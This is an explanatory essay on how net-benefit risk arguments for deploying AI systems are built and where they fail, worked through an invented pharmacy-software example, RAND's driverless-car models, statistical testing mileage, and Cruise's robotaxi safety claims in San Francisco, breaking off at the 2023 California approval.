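# Net-benefit risk arguments for new AI deployments: how they are built and where they fail

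## How a net-benefit argument for an AI system is put together

A net-benefit argument is an argument that a system should be used because its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, compared with some alternative. Companies and public bodies often make such arguments when they want to give a risky job to artificial intelligence (AI). They usually begin with harms that people now cause or fail to prevent, such as deaths in crashes caused by human drivers, tumours that radiologists miss on scans, or burglaries that police patrols don't stop. They then claim that the AI system would do better, and usually promise that somebody will regulate it.

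"Expected" has its statistical meaning here, so each harm is weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten deaths counts as 0.01 deaths. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, lists this product of probability and severity as one of five common meanings of "risk" and as the standard one among professional risk analysts.

Written out in full, the argument runs:

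1. The present way of doing things causes an amount of harm, H0.
2. The AI system, doing the same job, would cause an amount of harm, H1.
3. H1 is smaller than H0, or else other benefits of the system outweigh the difference.
4. Safeguards will hold down the risks that remain.
5. Therefore, people should put the system into use.

The baseline is the alternative that supplies H0, such as an average human driver, two radiologists reading each scan, or ordinary police patrol. Premise 4 is the safeguard condition that somebody will regulate, monitor or supervise the system. The conclusion also depends on a principle that advocates seldom write down, which is that people ought to choose the option with the better total. Hansson calls this the "weighing principle" and counts it among the myths, because it ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits.

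The premises reduce to one line of arithmetic:

net benefit = exposure × (baseline harm rate − system harm rate) + other benefits − new harms

Exposure is the amount of activity: miles driven, scans read, shifts patrolled. The two harm rates are harms per unit of that activity. Other benefits include saved time, lower cost and access for people who had no service before. New harms are those the old way of doing things never caused. To add the terms, an analyst has to express them all in one unit, which means deciding, for example, how many hours of a nurse's time are worth one injury.

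The safeguard condition has no separate term. Safeguards work by lowering the system's harm rate or the new harms, so anyone who estimates those two numbers is already assuming something about how well the safeguards will work. If a developer measured the harm rate with trained staff ready to step in, premise 2 holds only where such staff are available.

### One system, two baselines

Take an invented case. A group of hospitals fills one million prescriptions a year. One pharmacist checks each of them, and 50 errors in every 100,000 prescriptions slip past the check and harm a patient. A company offers software that would do the checking alone and let through 30 harmful errors per 100,000. It would also free pharmacists' time, which the hospitals value as highly as the prevention of 20 harmful errors a year. And it would bring a harm of its own: false alarms would hold up urgent medicines,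 and 60 patients a year would suffer for it. The sum is

1,000,000 × (50 − 30)/100,000 + 20 − 60 = 200 + 20 − 60 = 160.

The hospitals come out ahead by the equivalent of 160 harmful errors a year. Now suppose that hospitals in the next region have two pharmacists check every prescription, and that only 20 harmful errors per 100,000 get past both. With that as the baseline, and everything else as before, the sum is

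1,000,000 × (20 − 30)/100,000 + 20 − 60 = −100 + 20 − 60 = −140.

With the same error rate, the software is a clear gain compared with one pharmacist and a clear loss compared with two. It is a net gain only when the baseline is above 34 harmful errors per 100,000.

The company can fairly reply that software replacing two pharmacists frees twice as much time as software replacing one, so the comparison should credit it with 40 instead of 20. That makes the total −120, which is still a loss. A better reply would be that the hospitals cannot hire the extra pharmacists, so the two-pharmacist baseline could not happen. Checking this requires evidence about the hospitals' budgets and hiring rather than measurements of the software.

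### Where the reasoning comes from

Risk analysts made net-benefit calculations long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, looked for a way to weigh a technology's benefits against the accidental deaths it causes. Starr assumed that societies reach an acceptable balance between the two through trial, error and correction. If so, past accident statistics reflect the trade-offs people have been willing to accept, and an analyst can use them to determine how much risk is acceptable from a new technology.

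Starr saw three patterns in the American figures. The public seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of dying from disease. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

Other analysts often cited these results as if they were laws. In *Revealed Preferences*, a 1975 research memorandum from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations on Starr's own data. The third-power rule came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work, and Starr had treated the whole wage as payment for risk. When Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2.00 an hour as ordinary pay for the labour, the cubic curve became nearly a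 straight line. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary activities had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them (natural hazards) arbitrarily because it had no benefit figure. The other three points gave a sixth power.

The inputs were just as uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per American per year. Otway and Cohen used a different, equally reasonable method and got about $100. They concluded that the results were too sensitive to the assumptions, and that simple mathematical laws of acceptable risk were unlikely to exist. They added that Starr had included proper caveats, which later users dropped.

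Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) raised a more basic objection in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They argued that deciding whether a risk is acceptable means choosing between alternatives. The answer depends on which alternatives are available and on the values and beliefs of the people choosing, so no "single all-purpose number" can express the risk a society will accept. They also observed that how a problem is defined, including which options are listed, often determines the decision.

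Baruch Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that people accept or reject risks as part of particular choices. A driver accepts the danger of the road to get somewhere, may accept more of it to pass a slow car, and may accept less by waiting until well after the bars close to drive home, if waiting is little trouble. The level of risk differs each time, and none of these levels is "acceptable" apart from the choice it belongs to.

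This changes how one reads the hospital example. The company's sum contained two options, but the hospitals have at least four. Suppose that the software and one pharmacist, working together, would let through 15 harmful errors per 100,000, and that an extra pharmacist's time costs as much as a freed pharmacist's time saves. Measured against present practice, the options look like this, with every figure in harmful errors per year:

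| Option | Harmful errors per 100,000 | Errors prevented | Staff time | False-alarm harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pharmacist (present practice) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Software alone | 30 | 200 | +20 | −60 | 160 |
| Two pharmacists | 20 | 300 | −20 | 0 | 280 |
| Software and one pharmacist | 15 | 350 | 0 | −60 | 290 |

The company was right that its software beats present practice, but the software is also the worst of the three changes the hospitals could make. Software alone is the best choice only if the hospitals value the pharmacist's time more than preventing 150 harmful errors a year. In that case, the main argument for the software is that it saves money, which may be a good reason to buy it but is a different argument from patient safety.

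Both ways of thinking still appear in current work on AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In one of its example scenarios, an organisation with a risk threshold of 0.25 considers a new system acceptable for deployment because its estimated risk score is 0.18. The organisation does not compare the system with any alternative. Fischhoff and colleagues criticised this search for an acceptable number, but the 2026 paper also covers tests of whether a new system is no worse than an existing one.

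*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the risk of harms that people might cause with and without the help of large language models. Analysts first build scenarios of how a harm might come about. They then quantify the scenarios, starting with the "baseline risk", the risk without any use of the models, which they estimate largely from historical frequencies and past incidents. The "marginal risk" is whatever the models add. The paper acknowledges a gap in the method, which is that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline.

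Marginal comparisons also become misleading if the baseline drifts over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that developers who compare each new model with those already available may come to accept steadily more dangerous models, since some widely available ones lack adequate safeguards. Each release may look only slightly riskier than the last, so these comparisons can miss the total increase in risk.

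### Four places to look

The weak points of a net-benefit argument tend to be the baseline, the evidence for the system's harm rate, the unstated conditions, and the division of gains and losses among people.

When choosing a baseline, it helps to ask what would happen if the system were not deployed and what else the same money could buy. An average baseline can mislead. The hospitals' figure of 50 harmful errors might combine one hospital with 75 and another of equal size with 25. Software with a rate of 30 would cut errors by more than half at the first and raise them by a fifth at the second. Baselines also change over time. If better training lowered the pharmacists' own rate to 34 next year, most of the software's advantage would be gone.

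Evidence for the system's harm rate is often weaker than it looks, because serious harms are rare. Suppose the company tested its software on 10,000 prescriptions and found 3 harmful errors, which gave the figure of 30 per 100,000. Compared with one pharmacist, the software breaks even at 46 per 100,000. Software with that error rate would produce three or fewer harmful errors in a test of that size about one time in three, so the test gives the hospitals little reason to rule out that the software has no net benefit.

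Hansson gives an example of how harm can hide in ordinary variation. Three chemicals each cause a disease in 0.5 percent of the 1,000 people exposed to them, so each has about five victims. The first causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify every victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, which shows up in the statistics, though nobody can tell which patients the chemical made ill. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 percent. That is 105 cases instead of an expected 100, and chance alone commonly moves such a count by nine or ten. An AI system that makes a common error slightly more common is like the third chemical, so the absence of visible victims is weak evidence that it is safe.

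Sometimes the developer has instead measured a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the result people care about, such as test accuracy in place of deaths avoided. For example, a company might report that its software flags 95 percent of dangerous prescriptions. That figure is relevant, but injuries may not fall if doctors who are tired of false alarms click past the warnings. The developer needs separate evidence that improving the surrogate improves the outcome.

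A net-benefit argument also very often depends on hidden conditionals, which are conditions that must hold for the argument to work but that the advocate leaves unstated or takes for granted. A typical one is "Regulators will receive accurate data." The hospital argument assumes that the patients resemble those in the test, that the company's updates will not make the software worse, and that somebody will remember how to check prescriptions by hand when the system goes down. Hidden conditionals differ from the safeguard condition because nobody has promised to meet them, so nobody is obviously at fault when they fail. A safeguard condition can also contain hidden conditionals. For example, an inspector with no budget and no access to records would satisfy the wording of premise 4 without lowering the harm rate.

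An estimate of new harms should also cover uses the developer did not plan for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. An analyst without such a list tends to leave out some new harms, which in effect counts them as zero.

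A distributional effect is the way benefits and harms fall on different groups, which a single total does not show. Most of the 60 patients whose urgent medicine comes late are not among the 200 whom the software spares a wrong dose. Under Fischhoff's 1994 proposal, a technology has an acceptable level of risk only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Fischhoff offered this as a principle from which to work out practical compromises, and as an alternative to the usual test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

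### Sound arguments, and the cost of saying no

Net-benefit arguments can still be sound, because the arithmetic is valid and the premises are sometimes true. The case for the software is good if the hospitals cannot hire more pharmacists or pay for a pharmacist to work alongside it, if a large trial has shown that fewer patients come to harm with it, and if someone has a plan for the patients whom false alarms delay. Pointing out that the software makes mistakes does not refute this case, since the pharmacist makes more.

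Refusing the software also harms patients. If the hospital group turns it down and changes nothing else, it will continue to have 500 harmful errors a year instead of 300 errors and 60 delays. The extra victims are hard to see. A patient whose medicine the software delays can be identified and has an obvious grievance, but a patient it would have saved never learns of it, because the injury looks like those hospitals have always caused. Officials who answer only for the visible harm therefore have a reason to refuse too often, while companies that profit from sales have a reason to push for approval.

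There is usually a third option besides deploying or rejecting the system, which is to gather more evidence first, and the formula applies to that too. Suppose the hospitals ran the software silently alongside the pharmacists for 100,000 prescriptions, about five weeks' work, and checked which of its mistakes would have harmed a patient. A system at the break-even rate of 46 harmful errors per 100,000 prescriptions would show 30 or fewer less than 1% of the time. The delay would give up about a tenth of the yearly gain, or 16 harmful errors that the software would have prevented. Most people would accept that delay for the information, but a ten-year trial would be harder to justify.

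In *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (*Science*, 2015), Fischhoff argues that formal analysis can be a valuable aid to people who understand its limits. Those limits come from the ethical judgments analysts make when they set the terms of an analysis and the scientific judgments they make while carrying it out. Choosing the baseline is mostly an ethical judgment, and estimating the harm rate is mostly a scientific one.

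Fischhoff's 1994 paper has a sensible rule for what should follow from a result. If a technology fails the test, its backers must either offer the people it affects a better bargain or show why it deserves an exception. If it passes, its opponents must explain why it should have to meet a stricter standard.

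## RAND's case for allowing driverless cars before they are nearly perfect

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, estimates how many more people would die if driverless cars were kept off the road until they were nearly perfect. It compares letting the public buy the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer, which some people would call nearly perfect. Waiting did not reduce road deaths in the long run under any of the conditions tested. At best, deaths were about the same under both policies, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

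The title comes from the saying that the perfect is the enemy of the good. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already applied it to these cars, adding that developers might never reach perfection or might go out of business trying. Written out, the 2017 argument runs:

1. Human drivers kill more than 37,000 people a year in the United States, and human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes.
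2. A driverless car that is 10 percent safer than the average driver kills fewer people per mile from its first day.
3. Driverless cars improve faster when there are many of them on the road.
4. So letting them in at 10 percent saves more lives over the following decades than waiting for 75 or 90 percent.
5. Therefore, regulators should not hold out for near-perfection.

The 10 percent threshold is measured against the average human driver, but launching early also has to be better than waiting. The safeguard condition requires someone to check that the cars really are 10 percent safer. If they aren't, the people at risk include pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never chose to use a driverless car.

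The 90 percent figure in the first premise counts the crashes that people cause but not those they avoid, so it cannot show what a computer would do in their place. The Mercatus Center, a policy research centre, made the common inference in its comments on the US regulator's 2016 policy, calling it "reasonable to assume" that automation could avoid the majority of road deaths. A computer is never drunk, distracted or tired, but Kalra and Paddock, in the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, put the share of fatal crashes involving those factors at 41, 10 and 2.5 percent respectively. They warned that the shares overlap and that a factor can be present without causing the crash. Other human errors include speeding and misjudging what another driver will do, and a computer can misjudge that too.

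### The model and its two published futures

Kalra and Groves did not feed the 90 percent figure into their calculations. Their model, which they documented separately in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, is at heart a sum repeated for each year:

road deaths = miles driven by people × their death rate + miles driven by computers × their death rate

The user supplies everything on the right-hand side: how much mileage grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when driverless cars arrive and how far they spread, how much extra travel they encourage, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then compares deaths in a future with driverless cars to deaths in a future without them.

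Extra travel can offset the gains from safer cars. If cars are 10 percent safer per mile but their convenience leads people to travel more than 11 percent further, they save no lives overall, since 0.9 × 1.11 is almost exactly 1.

Kalra and Groves modeled 500 futures with different inputs. Early launch saved more lives than waiting in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article for general readers, describes two of these futures in detail.

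In the first future, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10 percent safer than the average driver. Most people are wary, and the cars take 40 years to account for 80 percent of all miles travelled. But they improve quickly, and by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than today's drivers. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second future, regulations keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People are more willing to buy them, so the cars reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

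A simplified version of the sum shows where the difference comes from. It assumes that 37,000 people would die every year without driverless cars, that the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line to 80 percent and stays there, that their safety rises in a straight line from 10 percent at launch to 90 percent, and that every car on the road gets the latest software. The early launch then saves about 777,000 lives and the late one about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's because travel grows in RAND's version. But the ratio of the late total to the early one is nearly the same (0.51, against RAND's 0.53), so the simple version is good enough for testing the assumptions one at a time.

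| Policy | Launch | Cars 90 percent safer from | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early launch, as RAND assumed | 2020 | 2035 | 777,000 |
| Early launch, but the cars never improve | 2020 | never | 89,000 |
| Waiting, as RAND assumed | 2040 | 2040 | 400,000 |
| Waiting, if testing alone perfects the cars by 2035 | 2035 | 2035 | 533,000 |
| Waiting, if testing alone perfects the cars by 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | 799,000 |

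Almost nine-tenths of the lives saved in the first row come from improvement after the launch. The cars that regulators would be approving, which are 10 percent better than a human driver, account for 89,000. As the waiting rows show, the advantage of launching early depends on the length of the wait. If developers could perfect the cars by 2035 without selling any, that advantage would shrink by about a third. If they could do it by 2025, the advantage would disappear, because an early launch with equally fast improvement also saves about 800,000 lives.

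The argument depends most on its third premise, that deployment itself makes the cars improve. This premise explains why the early cars get so good so quickly and why the cautious policy has to wait until 2040. It is sensible, because developers train the software on road experience and in 2017 had only small fleets with safety drivers at the wheel. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that the two policies might do equally well if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but called that implausible. However, the model does not predict how fast the cars will improve. As its documentation makes clear, the user enters that as an input. The agreement among 500 futures is useful because it shows that the conclusion holds for many different inputs, but it isn't evidence that any of those inputs is right.

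The same arithmetic gives little support to the 10 percent threshold. If the cars were 10 percent *more* dangerous than the average driver in 2020 and 90 percent safer by 2035, the total number of lives saved by 2070 would drop from 777,000 to about 771,000, because few people would own the cars while they were more dangerous. Kalra and Groves did not propose launching cars that are worse than people, but somebody who cares only about that total has hardly any reason to object. The threshold needs a different justification, such as a duty not to endanger people today for the sake of people later.

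### How many miles it takes to know

Kalra and Paddock had already shown how hard it would be to tell whether a car meets any such threshold. They began with the easiest test, in which the cars never kill anyone. If a car has probability F of causing a death on any given mile, it has probability (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without one. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no worse than the human one, a tester has to drive until a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. In general, for confidence C,

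n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real cars will eventually kill somebody, so the more realistic test counts deaths and checks whether the rate is lower than the human rate by more than chance would explain. With H for the human rate and λ for the car's rate, the distance required is roughly

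n = λ × (2.487 / (H − λ))².

The number 2.487 combines two standard statistical requirements. A car that is no better than a human driver must have at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and a car that is better must have an 80 percent chance. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap makes the test about four times longer.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years for the 100 cars, to show that driverless cars are 20 percent safer than people. For cars that are 5 percent safer, it would take 215 billion miles. They didn't publish a figure for 10 percent, the threshold in the later report, but their formula gives about 51 billion miles, or about 2,300 years.

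Fifty-one billion miles is less than 2 percent of what Americans drive in a year, and driverless cars spreading as fast as they do in RAND's first scenario would cover it within a few years of going on sale. The evidence that the cars were safe enough for the road would therefore come only after they were in use. RAND's case assumes that regulators can recognise a car that is 10 percent safer than a human driver, but RAND acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had an accepted method for making that comparison.

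Crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show an improvement in them. Showing a 20 percent improvement takes about 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Both are surrogates for deaths, though, and a car that has fewer minor crashes may not have proportionately fewer fatal ones. People also don't report every crash and injury, which makes the rates for human drivers uncertain.

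The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but by 2022 it had risen to about 1.35 (one death per 74 million miles). A car that only just met the 10 percent threshold against the 2013 rate would have had a death rate 27 percent below the 2022 rate.

Kalra and Paddock wanted developers to add simulation and other kinds of testing, though they expected uncertainty to remain even then. They also proposed pilot studies before widespread use, and regulation designed from the start to include collecting evidence and revising the rules. The pilots are in slight tension with the 2017 argument, because a pilot can limit the number of cars until the evidence comes in, while the lives saved in the 2017 scenarios depend on cars spreading widely.

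### RAND's own reservations

Kalra did not think the numbers were enough to decide when to allow driverless cars. She thought the right moment was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. In RAND's article she warned that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt", which might lead to more deaths than anything else. Something close to this happened to one company in October 2023, when a collision in San Francisco led Cruise to suspend its robotaxis. The model does not include backlash, so its estimate that waiting would lose half a million lives assumes that the public stays calm.

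RAND also published a web tool that let readers try their own inputs. The tool's page, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), describes the forces behind the projections as "deeply uncertain". Gifts from RAND's supporters and RAND's own income funded the project.

RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It stated that neither he nor the companies had any influence on the report. Readers can check the arithmetic, and outside experts reviewed the report before publication. A tie like this would matter most in judgments that no reviewer can check, such as whether the cars could plausibly improve quickly without being sold.

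### Which driver, and whose risk

In the same year, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry said in its second rule that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if it promises at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Under its third rule, if that condition is met, risks that technology cannot remove are acceptable. "Positive risk balance" now means that an automated vehicle should cause no more harm overall than human driving, and preferably less. The German car industry adopted this criterion, and it is one of the grounds for accepting risk in ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains.

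A 10 percent improvement meets this standard if the comparison is fair. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, doubt that it usually is, and think a 10 percent improvement would not be enough even if it were. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of comparing a new automated car that has the latest safety equipment and drives on empty city streets in good weather with the "average human driver" in the statistics. That driver has a 12-year-old car with dated equipment, drives sometimes in snow or at twilight, on dangerous secondary roads, and is occasionally drunk. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous class of road has about five times the death rate of the safest.

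The 41 percent figure for alcohol shows how much the choice of comparison driver matters. If drunk drivers cover few of the miles, and none of the deaths in those crashes would have happened without alcohol, sober driving has about 59 percent of the average death rate. A car 10 percent safer than average would then be about 50 percent more dangerous than a sober driver (0.90 / 0.59 = 1.53). Some of those crashes would have happened anyway, so the true gap is smaller, but a careful person who bought a car at RAND's threshold could still easily end up less safe. RAND's model has inputs for how many miles driverless cars take over but none for whose miles they are, so it treats the driving they replace as average.

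*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a stricter version of positive risk balance, which compares automated cars with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a person. This would address another of Koopman and Widen's worries, which they call risk subsidy. They imagine automated cars with 10 percent fewer deaths than the national fleet, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, a feature that many older cars lack. The computer driver is more dangerous than a person driving the same car would be, but the lives saved by the braking hide this.

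Some evidence suggests this has happened with driver assistance, in which a person has to keep watching the road. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis of one such feature by Noah Goodall, which estimated that early users crashed 11 percent more often with it on than with it off, though they still crashed much less often than the average American car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that partial automation added no safety benefit beyond that of features such as emergency braking. Its president told Reuters that emergency braking halves rear-end collisions and cuts collisions with pedestrians by 30 percent, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). These findings are not evidence about fully driverless cars, but they do suggest that putting emergency braking in every ordinary car is a cheap third option alongside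 early launch and waiting.

Risk transfer is a change that lowers total harm but raises it for an identifiable group. Koopman and Widen illustrate it with two deliberately extreme cases. In one, road deaths halve, but everyone who is hurt is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but all the remaining ones happen because automated cars roll through stop signs. They also quote Goodall, who notes that a car which kills 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians may be unacceptable even though it saves a net 900 lives.

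Koopman and Widen also see a transfer of risk over time, because today's road users take extra risk to make the cars safer for future ones. This is the main ethical question in RAND's argument, since most of the lives it projects would be saved are decades away. Courts do not weigh harms this way either. Koopman and Widen remark that a person who has saved 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they would hold a computer driver that runs a red light to the same negligence standard as a human driver.

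They add that putting the same software in every car lets the whole fleet learn from one car's experience, but also lets one faulty update cause a cluster of serious crashes before anyone can withdraw it. Such clusters violate the mileage formulas' assumption that failures are independent. A good record over 300 million miles is weak evidence that the next update will be safe.

### What a defender can answer

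RAND's defenders can accept several of these points and keep the argument. Kalra and Paddock noted that users of their mileage formulas could replace the average driver with another benchmark. RAND's model has an input for improvements in ordinary cars, so an analyst can rerun it with emergency braking in all of them. That would shrink the benefit of both an early and a late launch.

Refusing to allow safer cars also shifts risk onto pedestrians, some of whom those cars would have saved. Scanlon describes the harm from holding back a safety technology as a burden that keeps accumulating, and gives airbags as an example of a slow start. Engineers proposed them in the 1950s, and carmakers first sold them to the public in the early 1970s. The usual reply is that a drug company may not skip the trial of a cancer drug on the grounds that patients will die while it runs. The security writer Bruce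 Schneier sets out both arguments in *AI vs. Human Drivers* and finds both compelling.

The analogy to drug approval works well for deciding how much evidence to demand, but less well for deciding how safe the cars must be. Regulators approve drugs that are modestly better than existing ones, after a trial. RAND's threshold is similarly modest, but it comes without a trial.

Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, a 2026 newsletter article, proposes a two-part standard to address the objections about distribution. Automated cars would have to cut deaths, injuries and crashes tenfold on average, and they could not be worse than human drivers in any setting where they are allowed to operate. The second part would stop a company from hiding a dangerous record on one kind of road behind a good average. The first part, though, is the same as RAND's 90 percent policy, and it would cause the same harm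 from waiting unless developers can reach tenfold safety in a few places first and expand from there. A defender of early launch could adopt the second part without the first.

### The launch that didn't happen

In RAND's first scenario, early adopters were queuing to buy driverless cars in 2020. GreenCars (2026), a car-buying site, reported early that year that no consumer vehicle anywhere drove itself without human supervision. The closest may have been a limited Mercedes-Benz system that drives itself in some conditions but can prompt the driver to take over (ABC7 News, *Silicon Valley AI company unveils first fully autonomous car you can buy*). Tesla had claimed for almost a decade that its cars had the necessary hardware, but it had not enabled unsupervised driving on customers' cars (Understanding AI, *Why it might not make sense for you to own a self-driving car*).

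The delay happened because the technology was harder to develop than expected, not because the federal government demanded perfection. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and need no approval before sale, and the federal guidelines for automated cars in 2017 were voluntary. In the simplified sum above, moving the launch to 2027 and everything else back by seven years cuts the lives saved by 2070 from 777,000 to about 590,000, a loss that no change in the safety threshold would have prevented.

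Driverless cars arrived as company-owned taxis. Tesla had more than 200 running without safety drivers in Texas and Florida by September 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one* that some customers may get a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, this year, but that almost all Cybercabs will stay in the company's own fleet. By December, robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents, while Ford planned hands-free assistance for a $28,350 electric pickup, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

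RAND compared selling driverless cars early with selling them late, but robotaxi fleets fit neither case. They resemble the pilot studies that Kalra and Paddock recommended in 2016. A company that owns its cars can choose the streets, update every car at once and take them all off the road if problems appear. It can also collect millions of miles of driverless experience, and publish a crash record as Waymo has, without selling any cars. This weakens the premise that only a mass launch would improve the cars quickly, though fleets are still a form of deployment and the people around them still bear the risk. The baseline also changes, because robotaxis replace city trips, many of them in taxis, rather than average American driving.

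Fully self-driving cars may yet be sold to consumers. Tensor, which builds them for private buyers, planned to start selling in the United Arab Emirates in late 2026 and in the United States in 2027. Broderick (2026) found in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* that Americans are warming to the idea, although many still don't want to give up the wheel completely.

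## Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), made much the same argument as RAND, but it had a driving record to go with it. By February 2023 its cars had covered a million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly all of them in San Francisco. In a blog post that April, Cruise (2023) reported that the cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting. They had 92 percent fewer collisions in which they were the main cause, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. The argument ran:

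1. Human drivers do enormous harm. Nearly 46,000 people died on American roads in 2022.
2. On the same streets, Cruise's cars crash about half as often as people do.
3. RAND projected that cars only 10 percent safer than the average driver could prevent 600,000 deaths over 35 years, and Cruise's cars look much safer than that.
4. Regulators will watch the cars and can take them off the road.
5. Therefore, Cruise should expand.

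Cruise made the first three claims itself, and California's regulators supplied the fourth.

The claim about lives saved has the least support in Cruise's driving record, because a million miles is far too few to estimate a death rate. Ordinary drivers would cover that distance without killing anyone about 99 times in 100.

### The ride-hail drivers

Americans have roughly one reported collision for every 515,000 miles they drive. Cruise reasonably objected that this figure leaves out unreported small collisions, counts a two-car crash only once and mixes city streets with empty rural roads. It worked with transportation institutes at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech to get a figure for San Francisco.

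Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports on a study of ride-hail drivers over 5.6 million miles in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, excluding some of the faster roads. The drivers came from two fleets, the larger of which belonged to Maven, a GM subsidiary. They had 64.9 crashes per million miles, more than 30 times the national rate of reported collisions.

Ride-hail drivers are a good baseline for the trips robotaxis replace, because they do the same job. But Cruise concluded that its cars had outperformed "the average human driver in San Francisco", whom nobody had measured. Ride-hail drivers may well crash more often than residents driving themselves, because they watch an app and stop at unfamiliar kerbs. CleanTechnica (2023) quoted an analyst who thought the ride-hail comparison made Cruise look better, and who found that Cruise did worse than the average human on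 a national baseline. The national baseline has the faults Cruise described, so neither comparison settles whether its cars were safer than the average human driver. Cruise itself used both kinds of data, taking its death toll from all American roads and its crash comparison from slow city streets.

The claim that Cruise's cars were the main cause of 92 percent fewer collisions than human drivers is the weakest of the three. Cruise itself judged who had contributed most to each of its cars' collisions, and it assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of theirs. It also developed the statistical model that combined the two fleets' crash counts.

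The estimated reduction also depends on which collisions are counted. Cruise's sensors can detect the tap of a hand, so the company tried to leave out contacts that a human driver would not have reported. That is fair in principle, but comparing all 36 collisions from the first million miles with the finished study's figure of 64.9 gives a reduction of 45 percent. Cruise's own estimates rose to 65, 94 and 74 percent when it used the finished study, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*.

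The injury figure is better supported. The human drivers had 11.8 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles, so a 73 percent reduction means Cruise's cars had about three. Drivers with the human rate would have three or fewer in a million miles less than 1 percent of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. With so few crashes, though, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 25 to 95 percent. Whether the reduction means the cars were safer than people depends on how typical the ride-hail drivers were.

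### The August 2023 approval

Two state agencies oversaw Cruise. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars are safe enough for the road, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid passenger services. Until August 2023 Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in part of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August the commission gave Cruise and its competitor Waymo wider authority to charge fares (CPUC, 2023), which let Cruise do so anywhere in the city at any hour.

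CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which set out the reasons for the decision, does not include the comparison with ride-hail drivers. The commission cited safer roads among the potential benefits and called Cruise's safety record good, but it had no performance standard for the company to meet. Its rules required a passenger safety plan, and it found Cruise's plan complete and reasonable. It left assessing the cars' driving ability to the DMV.

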